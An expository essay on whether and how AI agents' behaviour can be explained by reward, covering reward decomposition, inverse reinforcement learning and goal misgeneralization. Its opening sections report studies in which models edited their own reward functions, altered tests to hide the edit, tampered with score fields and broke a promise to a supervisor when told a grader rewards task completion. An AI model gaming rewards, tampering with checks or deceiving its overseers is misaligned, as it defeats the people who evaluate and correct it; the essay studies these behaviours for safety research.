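As evidence for his remaining claim, Turner cites *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic in which researchers trained a model on increasingly serious kinds of gaming and then gave it a chance to edit its own reward function. Turner says it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, but the paper reports 45 of 32,768, including 7 in which the model also altered tests that would have exposed the edit. Both rates are well below 1%, so the correction doesn't weaken his argument much. However, a low rate of tampering is weaker evidence about other kinds of reward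 optimization, and Turner acknowledges that there was no experimental data on an agent that chooses actions because they bring reward. Different motives can produce the same behavior, and a model's written remark that it wants a high reward is also ambiguous.

Some cases are also hard to classify as either reward tampering or specification gaming. One reply to Turner's later essay describes an AI that had to make a function run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The commenter thought this looked like reward tampering and doubted that the distinction was a natural one. Another commenter classed the timer as an input to the reward function, much like a camera, which would make this specification gaming. I think the distinction is most useful for judging a reward explanation when treated as a counterfactual. A file that stores the agent's score would be useful to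 an agent that wants the score, but not to one that wants its code to pass the tests.

Turner made two falsifiable predictions. He expects that nobody will publish a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets all of these conditions:

- Given a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, it picks the reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks.
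- The behavior came from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations of reward maximization.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

The other prediction is about a stronger result, that the behavior also doesn't depend on what the model has read about AI. Researchers could show this by replicating the behavior in a model trained on no text about AI, by reliably removing the stereotypes about AI and finding that the behavior remains, or by tracing it to the dynamics of reinforcement learning alone.

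### Evidence from 2026

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), the full paper from the OpenAI and Apollo Research project, reports the closest test of whether models act on what they have learned about reward. The researchers took intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training, and further trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The difference in how the two copies write code measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the users'.

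The grader's and the users' preferences must conflict in this test. In early trials that gave one party's preference at a time, models inferred that the other parties probably shared it, so following the grader's taste could have been an attempt to please the user.

Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more as reinforcement learning went on, while their preferences among the other parties changed comparatively little. The researchers also tested honesty by having a model promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then giving it a task that required the tool. A late version of o3 broke its promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, but only 9% of the time when the two preferences were swapped. An early version broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

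This is the kind of intervention Woodward's criterion requires. It supports the claim that the late model broke its promise because of what it had learned about the grader, though Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that the documents may differ in some way they didn't think of. The model decided using information it had learned about reward, with no reward signal present, so the result is compatible with Turner's equations.

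The promise test doesn't refute his prediction, because it doesn't show the model trying to influence the reward signal. The late model usually gave up the task when the documents said that the grader rewards honesty, but a model that valued honesty would also have kept its promise. Højmark and colleagues report an example that sets reward against the task more clearly. A user asked for a random odd number while a stray note mentioned a grader that rewards even ones, and a late version of o3 answered 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a series of such tests, in which a hint about reward conflicts with a direct instruction. The late version followed the hint more often than either the early version or the o3 that OpenAI released. It did so when the label was "score" or "grade" but not when it was "cost" or "loss", so it probably wasn't just copying a conspicuous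 hint. In the discussion below the post, its author says they can't tell whether the model wants reward for itself or as a means to something else.

In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), language models in controlled environments with deliberate loopholes learned several shortcuts, including tampering with an exposed score field. In *Greed Is Learned*, Che and Wu (2026) trained models in a synthetic sandbox called MoneyWorld with a running display of their payoff. The models pursued the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even in kinds of task they hadn't trained on. Turner said he didn't expect to see a reliable preference for reward across diverse tasks together with attempts to control the signal. These results show different parts of that combination, but none shows both, so his prediction still holds, though it looks less safe than it did.

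### Agents that use reward or value to choose

When Che and Wu rewrote the payoff display, their models followed the new payoffs each time without further training, because the display is part of what they observe. The corridor agent does not observe its reward, so changing that reward does not change its behavior without further training.

The same point holds in a simpler gambling task with two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. REINFORCE can train a network with no inputs to pull left every time. If the network is then frozen and the levers are swapped, it will keep pulling left forever. REINFORCE can also train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as inputs, with the levers swapped often during training. With its parameters frozen, this network will pull the wrong lever a few times after a swap, get no reward, and switch. Because the same policy-gradient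 method can produce both networks, knowing that an agent was trained with such a method isn't enough to conclude that reward plays no part in its decisions; one has to check its inputs. Some designs, such as the Decision Transformer, even take the total reward they should aim for as an input.

Planners, by contrast, use predicted reward to choose their actions. Before each move, AlphaGo, the Go program from Google DeepMind, searches through possible continuations, favoring those with a high estimated value plus a bonus for moves it has explored less. It estimates the value of a position partly with a trained network and partly by playing games out to the end and scoring each as +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. "It played there because it expected to win" therefore describes a calculation the program actually made. If someone reversed the sign of both the scores and the network's estimates,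 the program would search for ways to lose. But withholding the actual reward at the end of a match would not change its moves, since the search depends on predicted reward.

Q-learning agents can choose actions without searching. For each action a in state s, they learn a value estimate Q(s, a), which is the total reward they can expect after taking that action, and they pick the action with the highest estimate. These estimates enter every choice, but you can't tell from a single total what the agent expects to be rewarded for.

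### Splitting value by type of reward

Reward decomposition, the technique behind the bar charts for the highway-driving agents, addresses this with a separate estimate for each type of reward c:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a).

The agent picks the action with the highest total estimate. Suppose a mouse-like agent has one estimate for cheese and one for danger. Action A gets +0.8 for cheese and −0.5 for danger, and action B gets +0.4 and −0.2. The agent picks A because its total is +0.3, while B's is +0.2.

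| Change to the estimates | Total for A | Total for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |
| Remove the cheese estimate | −0.5 | −0.2 | B |
| Remove the danger estimate | 0.8 | 0.4 | A |

Removing the cheese estimate flips the choice and removing the danger estimate doesn't, so the agent chose A for the cheese and in spite of the danger. Danger still matters to this agent. A is ahead by 0.4 on cheese and behind by 0.3 on danger, so increasing the danger estimates by more than a third would make B the better option. The explanation "it went for the cheese" also leaves out how close the decision was.

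This explanation is faithful to the agent's estimates because the agent adds them up and compares the totals. Septon and colleagues give this as the advantage over saliency maps, which show which parts of the input a network is sensitive to. Researchers produce these maps after training, and they may not match how the network decides.

The estimates can still be wrong about the world. Perhaps there is no danger on the way to A, and the agent formed its −0.5 when it was still bumping into things. Something similar happened with the strategy-game agent that Anderson and colleagues trained. It predicted heavy penalties for harming friendly units but apparently never attacked one if it had another option. One participant, whose account of the agent the researchers scored highest, concluded that it was attacking the strongest enemy bases to die sooner and spare its allies. That may be a good reading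 of the estimates, but the allies were at little risk. Only 8 of the 124 participants noticed that the agent was overestimating this risk, and all 8 had seen the bars.

Septon and colleagues update each estimate separately, which can cause a subtler error. If each estimate is calculated as if all future actions will serve its own type of reward, then the speed estimate is based on a car that keeps accelerating and the lane estimate on one that keeps to the right, and the total may describe a drive that no single policy could produce. The labels may also mislead. The "cheese" estimate is named after the reward that trained it, but if the cheese was always in the same corner, the estimate may have come to track the corner. This is a form of goal misgeneralization that shows only when the cheese is somewhere else.

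### What outcome did the agent expect?

Even a correct decomposition doesn't show which future the agent expected. It may show that the agent went left for cheese, but not which piece of cheese it was after. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) call this expected future the agent's intended outcome and argue that nobody can, in general, recover it afterwards from an ordinary trained agent.

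The proof uses a small example. An agent starts at a fork, moves up or down, and then chooses between two final options. On either branch, one option gives a reward of 2 and the other gives 1. Without discounting, the best plan through either branch has a value of 2, so the starting point has a value of 2 whichever plan the agent has settled on. We can't tell from this value which outcome the agent expects, because adding up the future rewards discards that information.

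The theorem applies to agents that choose by value estimates, in environments with more than one best policy, when those estimates are the only evidence available. Someone who had the full table of estimates and a map of the environment could see which way the agent went at the fork and follow its highest-valued actions from there. Yau and colleagues would reply that this simulation shows where the agent will go now, which may differ from what its estimates were based on. The world may have behaved differently in training, or the agent may have learned from an unrepresentative set of stored experiences. The paper sets aside the network's internal activations, so the proof has no bearing on what researchers might find there.

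Yau and colleagues collect the missing information during training. Alongside each value estimate, the agent learns a "belief map" H(s, a), which records the discounted number of times it expects to visit each later state and take each action there. Whenever the algorithm updates Q with a reward, it updates H in the same way with a visit. In the corridor, the map for going right from cell 4 would hold 1 for cell 4, 0.9 for cell 5, 0.81 for cell 6 and 0.729 for cell 7. Multiplying each entry by the reward in that cell and adding up the results gives 0.729, the same as the value estimate. They prove that this sum always equals the value estimate if Q and H are both tables that start at zero.

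The maps can explain mistakes that watching the agent would not. In blackjack, an agent that had learned from a small, fixed set of past games stopped drawing cards too early. Its belief map showed that it greatly overestimated its chance of going bust, so its caution came from a false expectation rather than from a stronger dislike of losing. The guarantee doesn't carry over to deep Q-learning, which replaces the tables with networks that start from random parameters. The maps still looked informative in experiments with networks, but Yau and colleagues warn that they could show an intention the agent doesn't have.

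## Recovering reward weights from behavior and checking what else fits

An observer often has only a record of what the agent did, without the training script or the agent's estimates. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from this record. Before looking at any data, the observer chooses which features φ the reward may depend on, such as speed or being on the cheese. The observer also chooses a planner, which is an assumption about how the agent turns a reward into actions, for instance that it always takes the best action available. An algorithm then searches for feature weights w under which this planner would produce the agent's actions.

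Both choices limit the possible answers. An observer who leaves safety off the list can't discover that the robot's reward function weights speed above safety, and one who assumes flawless planning has to treat every mistake as something the reward function favors.

### Two ways to fit the weights

The two standard methods summarize a policy π by its feature expectations,

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

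which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy can expect to collect. Because the reward of a state is w · φ(s), the value of the policy is w · μ(π).

Maximum-margin IRL assumes that the agent's own policy, π_E, is better than every alternative. It looks for the weights that put π_E as far as possible ahead of its closest rival:

maximize, over all w with ‖w‖ ≤ 1, the smallest value of w · [μ(π_E) − μ(π)] for any rival π.

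The limit ‖w‖ ≤ 1 on the length of w stops the algorithm from widening the margin just by making all the weights larger.

Maximum-entropy IRL allows for mistakes. It assumes that behavior becomes exponentially more likely as its value rises:

P(π_E | w) = exp(w · μ(π_E)) / Σ exp(w · μ(π)),

where the sum runs over everything the agent might have done. The algorithm picks the weights that make the observed behavior most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. This assumption fits several sets of human data better than perfect choice does, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, acknowledge. But people also make the same mistakes over and over, and the method can take a repeated mistake for a preference.

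In the training corridor, where the cheese is always at the far end, the straight walk from cell 4 has feature expectations of (0.729, 0.729), and the route that starts with a step to the left has (0.590, 0.590). Weights of (1, 0) for cheese alone, (0, 1) for the far end alone and (0.5, 0.5) for both equally all favor the straight walk by the same amount. Weights of (2, −1), which reward cheese and penalize the far end, also fit. Watching the agent longer in this corridor would not show which weights are right, but moving the cheese would help distinguish them.

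The algorithms still return a single answer. Among weights of length 1, (1, 0) puts the straight walk 0.139 ahead of the detour, while (0.707, 0.707) puts it 0.196 ahead, so maximum-margin IRL returns the equal weights. The equal split comes from the limit on the length of w, and the penalty on large weights in maximum-entropy IRL has the same effect. The split could be mistaken for evidence that the agent cares equally about cheese and the far end, even though the designers rewarded only cheese.

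### What unlimited data would leave open

The corridor is easy to diagnose because two features always coincide. Other ambiguities remain however much the observer sees. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) classifies them by which changes to a reward function leave the data unchanged. In the paper, the reward can depend on a whole step, R(s, a, s′), where s′ is the state the agent reaches.

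The simplest such change is scaling. Multiplying every reward by 10 doesn't change which route is best, so a recovered weight of 8 on speed is meaningful only relative to the other weights.

Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Give every state s a number Φ(s), with 0 for states that end the run, and replace the reward by

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is 1 in cell 3 and 0 everywhere else. Entering cell 3 then adds a bonus of 0.9, and leaving it adds a penalty of 1. An agent in cell 4 that steps left gets the bonus immediately and the penalty one step later, discounted to 0.9. These cancel, so the detour is still worth 0.590 and the straight walk 0.729. The same happens on every route, because leaving a state cancels whatever Φ added on entering it. Only −Φ(s₀), from the starting state, remains, and the agent can't choose where it starts. A reward function with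 a bonus for entering cell 3 therefore fits an agent that never goes there.

Skalse and colleagues add a change to the reward that depends on how the environment works. If an action can lead to either of two states, the observer can move reward from one outcome to the other as long as the average stays the same. The reward for an impossible step, such as a jump from cell 1 to cell 7, can be anything.

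A noisy agent's behavior reveals more about its reward than a perfect agent's does. If the agent picks each action a with probability proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a)), an observer who knows β can work out from the frequency of each mistake how much value the agent loses by making it. This fixes the scale of the reward, but shaping or redistributing the reward still leaves every action probability unchanged. An agent that never errs shows only which actions are best, so any reward that keeps the same actions best also fits its behavior.

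Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity matters only if the rewards that fit the data give different answers to the question at hand. Any reward that makes the same walk best is enough to get a second agent to walk the same corridor. But the data can't establish why the first agent went right, because the list of "right" entries and the planner with stored weights produce identical data and need different explanations. Further analysis of the same data won't help, since Skalse and colleagues prove that anything calculated from the data is at least as ambiguous as the data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a later theoretical study, concludes that it will never be realistic to remove the ambiguity completely, except possibly in very narrow domains.

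### When the planner is also unknown

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the right planner. According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the standard assumptions about planners are wrong in most applications. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn when it must infer both the planner and the reward. They have biased humans in mind, but their theorem holds for any agent.

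They treat a planner p as a function that takes in a reward function R and returns a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. The observer in their setup already knows what the agent would do in every state, so there is nothing left to learn by watching. The theorem has two parts:

1. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
2. For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

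For part 1, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Part 2 is true by definition, since p can produce π only if some reward makes it do so. Without any assumption about the planner, then, behavior rules out no reward function. This ambiguity is worse than the ambiguity from shaping or scaling, because watching the agent in more environments may not help. It also affects anyone who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Whatever policy such a helper follows, it does at least half as badly as possible under some reward function consistent with the behavior.

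Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. For the corridor agent, which goes right in every cell, they look like this:

| Planner | Reward for going right | Reward for going left | Why the agent goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores reward | 0 | 0 | It goes right whatever the reward is |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | 1 is higher than 0 |
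| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | −1 is lower than 0 |

In general, the greedy planner is paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does in each state and 0 for everything else, and the anti-greedy planner is paired with the negative of that reward. All of these are absurd as accounts of a person, but the planner that ignores reward correctly describes the corridor agent if that agent is only a list of "right" entries. The greedy pair explains nothing, because it only relabels whatever the agent does as what the agent is rewarded for.

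### Why simplicity does not remove the degenerate pairs

A natural reply is that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy out of it with one short instruction, "apply p to R". So the program for the pair can't be much shorter than the program for the policy.
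2. Anyone who has the policy can build the degenerate pairs with a few more short instructions, such as "return π whatever the input" or "pay 1 if the action matches π".
3. So the degenerate pairs are within a small constant of the shortest compatible pair there is.

We can also negate both parts of the explanation we would like to accept. If a planner p with reward R fits the behavior, so does −p with −R, where −p reverses the sign of the reward before using it. The two reversals cancel and add almost nothing to the length of the program, so an agent that likes cheese and plans well is about as simple an explanation as one that hates cheese and plans as badly as it can.

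Armstrong and Mindermann go further and conjecture that the true account of a person is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to include, for example, how far an irrelevant number sways what people will pay, and why it seems to sway them more for chocolate than for wine. This argument is qualitative and depends on human psychology, so it may not carry over to a small trained agent. If it doesn't, choosing the simplest account of the agent would produce a tie between the true account and the degenerate ones instead of favoring a wrong one.

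Program length depends on the programming language, and in a suitably contrived language the true explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and restrict their claim to reasonable languages, in which the instructions above are short, though they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Other measures of simplicity don't do much better. Counting running time as well as length seems to penalize the greedy pair, which has to run the policy once for every action it considers, but a slightly longer program can recognize this case and run the policy only once. If the planner and the reward must be equally complex, a degenerate explanation can still use the planner that ignores reward in some states and the greedy planner in the rest.

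Ruling out the degenerate pairs requires an assumption about the planner or the reward that doesn't come from the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They infer that people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Assuming that the agent is usually competent, for example, rules out the anti-greedy planner. Assuming that rewards depend on where the agent is, not on what it does, rules out a reward for the act of going right. The planner that ignores reward is harder to exclude. When the reward is 0 everywhere, any action counts as competent, so we must also assume that the agent would have acted differently under a different reward, which is most of what a reward explanation was supposed to show.

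With a trained agent, the observer may be able to look inside and replace the assumption with a fact. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house and decides to call. Only one hand would beat hers, but Bob has been betting as if he had it. Alice may want his money and be judging her chances by the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be judging them by his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, one version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it was above a half, while the other would estimate it from Bob's manner and call when it was below a half. Reading the code would show which version she was, provided that a variable called something like "card estimate" really did what its name suggests. The variables in a neural network have no names,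 and working out what they represent is a research problem of its own.

### A reward for any change in a language model

With language models, the observer usually compares two versions, one from before the training in question and one from after it. Developers who train a model on a reward commonly add a penalty for straying from the earlier version. For a given prompt, the training looks for the probabilities π(y) of each response y that maximize

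J(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_before(y)],

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π_before(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for R(y) and substituting the result into J(π) gives

J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π*(y)].

The remaining sum is never negative, and it is 0 only when π equals π*. So π* is the best possible result of the training. If the training reaches it, then π_after = π*, and taking logarithms gives the reward:

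R(y) = β log[π_after(y) / π_before(y)] + β log Z.

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which response the model favors. The reward is therefore β times the log of how many times more likely the response has become, plus a constant for each prompt. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) starts from this relation but drops the β when rearranging it, which affects only the scale.

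But the formula also works in reverse. For any two models that can produce the same texts, it defines a reward R such that training the first model on R would produce exactly the second. Suppose a model answers "yes" and "no" with probability 0.5 each, and after some change the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. With β = 1 and a constant of 0, the formula assigns a reward of 0.47 to "yes" and −0.92 to "no". These rewards are the same whether developers rewarded agreement, trained the model on transcripts of agreeable people, or added random noise to its parameters and happened to get this result.

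So a reward's fit to a change in behavior is not, by itself, evidence that a reward caused the change. Like the greedy planner's reward, R only restates what the model does. A fitted reward is informative when it could have failed to fit, for example because it has only a few features, or because the observer fitted it to some prompts and checked it on others. Passing such a check supports the behavior claim, that the model acts as if it pursued the reward.

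### Recoveries from trained models

Most attempts to recover a language model's reward start with a model whose training reward is already known, so researchers can check the result. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, on a reward for less toxic text. They then used a maximum-margin method to recover the reward, fitting a single linear layer on top of a frozen copy of the original model. On 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one.

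This supports the behavior claim, but less strongly than it seems from the percentages. The method pairs non-toxic texts from the trained model with toxic texts from the original, so the distinction it finds is already built into its data. The recovered rewards also classified the sentences slightly better than the training reward did, so they can't be copies of it. Still, the recovery was not guaranteed to work, and it failed on a badly trained version of the smaller model, with an accuracy of 50%.

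Joselowitz and colleagues also saw non-identifiability in practice. Over 60 rounds of fitting to the smaller model, they found eight rewards that performed about equally well but assigned different values. Some mainly penalized toxic sentences and others mainly rewarded harmless ones. They count this as a strength, because a developer can pick the version that suits the task. Someone explaining the model, though, would have to choose between saying that it avoids abuse and saying that it favors civil text. Part of the difference is meaningless, because subtracting a constant from every reward turns a bonus for civil text into a penalty for toxic text without changing which response scores higher.

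Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity. Their algorithm concentrates on pairs of texts that the fitted reward ranks wrongly or almost equally, and requires a wider margin between them. They prove that fewer rewards satisfy the stricter constraints. But for the linear rewards in the proof, any reward that met the original margins can meet the stricter ones if all its weights are multiplied by a large enough number, because this widens every margin. The theorem therefore rules out some sizes of the weights but no additional ratios between them.

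The experiments of Patel and colleagues are more informative, partly because fit and accuracy came apart. They compared the recovered rewards with the training reward on a measure called STARC, a distance that disregards scale and constant shifts:

| Method | F1 score for classification (higher is better) | Distance from the training reward (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard maximum-margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
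| Standard maximum-entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware maximum-entropy, failures found from true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware maximum-entropy, failures found from its own margins | 0.802 | 0.822 |

According to the paper's text, the version that finds its own failures has the smallest distance, but these figures show the opposite. The reward that best predicted the preferences was farther from the true reward than either standard method's. An auditor without the training reward would see only the classification scores, so they would pick the reward that predicted best.

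Both teams also trained fresh models on the recovered rewards. For Patel and colleagues, this reduced the rate of toxic output to about 6%, compared with 9% for a reward from standard IRL and 4% for the original training reward. Retraining shows that a reward can produce the behavior, while a training claim is that it actually did. Here the researchers know what produced the behavior because they ran the original training themselves.

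Beigi and colleagues offer the best support so far for using IRL to make claims about training. They trained Llama-2-7B on five different known rewards. For each resulting model, they fitted a separate network to pick out its response when mixed with several from the original model, which amounts to estimating the log-ratio in the identity above. They report a correlation of 0.89 with the true rewards in the abstract and at least 0.89 in every case in the introduction, but their detailed results are a little lower, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. The recovered and true rewards agreed on which of two responses was better 84% to 88% of the time. So an auditor who already knows that developers trained a model on some reward, with a penalty of this kind, can use the method to estimate roughly what the reward was. The auditor can't use it to establish that such training happened,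 because the network would find a log-ratio between any two models.

Beigi and colleagues then retrained the original model on each recovered reward. GPT-4 preferred the retrained models to the ones they were meant to match in 46% to 49% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. But direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model toward preferred responses without building a separate reward, came slightly closer, at 49.6% against 48.1%. A method can therefore reproduce a model's behavior without finding its reward. They also broke the recovered rewards down into features. For a model prone to long-winded answers, these included features for restatement, needless caveats and padding. But these are features of the network that Beigi and colleagues fitted. To support a mechanism claim, they would have to find something corresponding in the language model and show that the model's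 answers depend on it.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) makes the recovered reward readable by having a language model write it as Python code. The system proposes reward programs, tests whether they give higher values to an expert's states than to a random agent's, and revises the best ones. On BabyAI, a set of simple maze tasks, eight expert demonstrations per task were enough to produce programs that separated the two perfectly. New agents trained on the programs often did as well as agents trained on the true reward, but in a task about opening a matching door they succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 79% for agents trained on the true reward.

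The expert in these mazes was a scripted bot that solves each level by a fixed algorithm and was never trained on any reward. The reward code that Sapora and colleagues recovered accurately describes what the bot achieves, and it supports a claim about how the bot behaves, but the claim that this reward trained the bot is false. They would have recovered the same code from a trained network that made the same moves.

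Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, come closest to explanations of the "speed above safety" kind. They borrowed a model of polite speech from psychology, in which a speaker chooses a remark u when the truth is s with probability

P(u | s) ∝ exp(α [w_inf U_inf + w_soc U_soc + w_pre U_pre]).

The three utilities U represent being informative, making the listener feel good and coming across in a certain way. α is how reliably the speaker picks the best remark. The researchers told language models that someone had, for example, baked a cake that deserved one star out of five, asked which of eight remarks the speaker would make, and fitted the weights to the answers. When the instructions were to make people feel good rather than inform them, the weight on informing fell and the weight on coming across well rose.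 This might mean that the models chose remarks more for how kind they made the speaker look than for how the listener would feel.

The results support a more modest behavior claim. On held-out answers, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights on the same three goals. This doesn't show that these are the right goals, and Murthy and colleagues allow that others might describe language models better. They also have some evidence for a training claim. They trained two open models on each of two sets of feedback, and the set that emphasizes truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher weight on informing. But the choice of starting model appeared to matter more than the choice of feedback, so "because of what it was rewarded for" would leave out much of the explanation.

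None of these studies reads or changes the internals of the model it explains to check whether a reward there influences its behavior. Separate research looks for a reward in the model's activations.

### Rewards that nobody can read

If the recovered reward isn't a short list of weights or a piece of code, it is probably a neural network, and that explanation needs explaining too. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*. They trained networks directly on the true reward, which should be easier than recovering it with IRL. In one small grid world, the agent earned 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise, and the network's outputs closely matched these rewards.

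A map of which pixels affected the output made the researchers suspicious, so they tested the network on situations they drew by hand. When they deleted the goal block while the agent was nowhere near it, the network gave a reward close to 1. When they added a second goal block and put the agent on top of the first, the network gave a reward close to 0. It had learned to give a high reward when no goal block was visible, which worked in training because the agent hides the block when it reaches it. An agent trained on this reward still did well, even with two goal blocks. But if the grid had contained an object that erased the goal blocks, the network would have rewarded the agent for going to that object instead. In the video game Seaquest, a similar network relied mostly on the part of the screen that displays the score.

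Some of the mess in a recovered reward is only shaping, which can be removed. In *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, Jenner and Gleave (2022) searched through all the shaped versions of a reward for the simplest, for instance the one with the most values near 0. When they added random shaping to a reward of 1 for a single goal square, the search recovered something close to the original. Rewards learned from demonstrations or from comparisons between pieces of behavior were still noisy after the same search. Since shaping couldn't account for this noise, they concluded that much of it was probably real error in what the networks had learned.

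## Testing the recovered reward in situations that separate it from its rivals

When several rewards fit the same behavior, an observer can put the agent in a situation where those rewards predict different actions. In the training corridor, the cheese and the far end are both to the right of cell 4, so an agent that walks right from there may be seeking the cheese, seeking the far end, or moving right regardless of what is there. Suppose the entrance has a door and the far end has a blank wall, so that the far end is recognizable.

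Test A moves the cheese to the entrance and changes nothing else. Test B mirrors the whole corridor, so the blank wall and the cheese are on the left and the door is on the right.

| What the agent does | Training corridor | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the cheese | Right | Left | Left |
| Seeks the far end | Right | Right | Left |
| Always moves right | Right | Right | Right |

If the agent goes right in Test A, it isn't seeking the cheese, but it could be heading for the far end or always moving right. If it goes left in Test B, it doesn't always move right, but it could be seeking the cheese or the far end. One such test can't separate all three explanations, because the agent has only two moves. Two tests can, because each explanation predicts a different pair of moves.

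The agent could also go left in Test A and right in Test B, which none of the three explanations predicts. An agent that moves right only when the cheese is at the far end would do this. The tests can therefore show that all three explanations are wrong, as long as the observer writes down the predictions beforehand, because someone who can add features to the reward afterwards can make it fit any result.

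If an agent acts as a cheese-seeker in both tests, that rules out only the rivals on the list. The agent might still be seeking anything yellow, so each further rival that matters to an explanation needs its own test.

### Competent agents with the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralization, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its designers trained it for. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

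This result, like going right in Test A, ruled out one explanation but left at least two others. The agent might have learned to move right or to go to the wall. To separate these, the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right.

The agent's critic, which predicts future reward, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Someone who took these values for the agent's goal would have expected it to stop at the wall.

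In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The explanation that the agent seeks the yellow line had fit its training behavior perfectly, but the agent mostly followed the color.

An agent can learn a wrong goal that matches the reward only part of the time during training. One agent earned rewards for opening chests and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of the keys.

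### When training permits the wrong goal

More varied training helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior when the coin was not in its usual place. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went on to collect them anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives a condition under which training can leave an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose the most an agent can earn in a run is 1, and the cheese is away from the far end in 1% of training runs. An agent that always seeks the far end earns the maximum in the other 99%, so even if it earns nothing in that 1%, its average is at most 0.01 below the best possible. Real training only gets close to the best average, and if it stops within 0.02, it may stop at this agent's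 policy. In general, if separating situations make up a share α of training and training gets within ε of the best average reward, the wrong goal can survive whenever α ≤ ε.

The theorem shows only that this can happen. Whether it does depends on what the network learns easily, which is why 2% was enough to make a large difference in CoinRun. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about environments where two goals lead to the same behavior during training, a situation it calls goal-environment ambiguity.

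The 2025 paper also analyzes a way to prevent the problem. An adversary chooses the training levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning that its reward falls furthest below what the best policy would earn. If the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the far end until the agent follows it. Any policy within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible reward in deployment, for any mix of levels. This guarantee assumes that the separating levels are available for training and that the reward is correct in them. In experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than ordinary training but still produced some agents with the wrong goal.

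An observer testing a reward explanation can use the adversary's strategy and search for situations in which the agent does worst by the reward it supposedly pursues. The condition on α also matters for claims about training. For example, "It seeks cheese because we rewarded cheese" is a weak inference if the cheese was almost always at the far end.

### Choices between hundreds of pairs of objects

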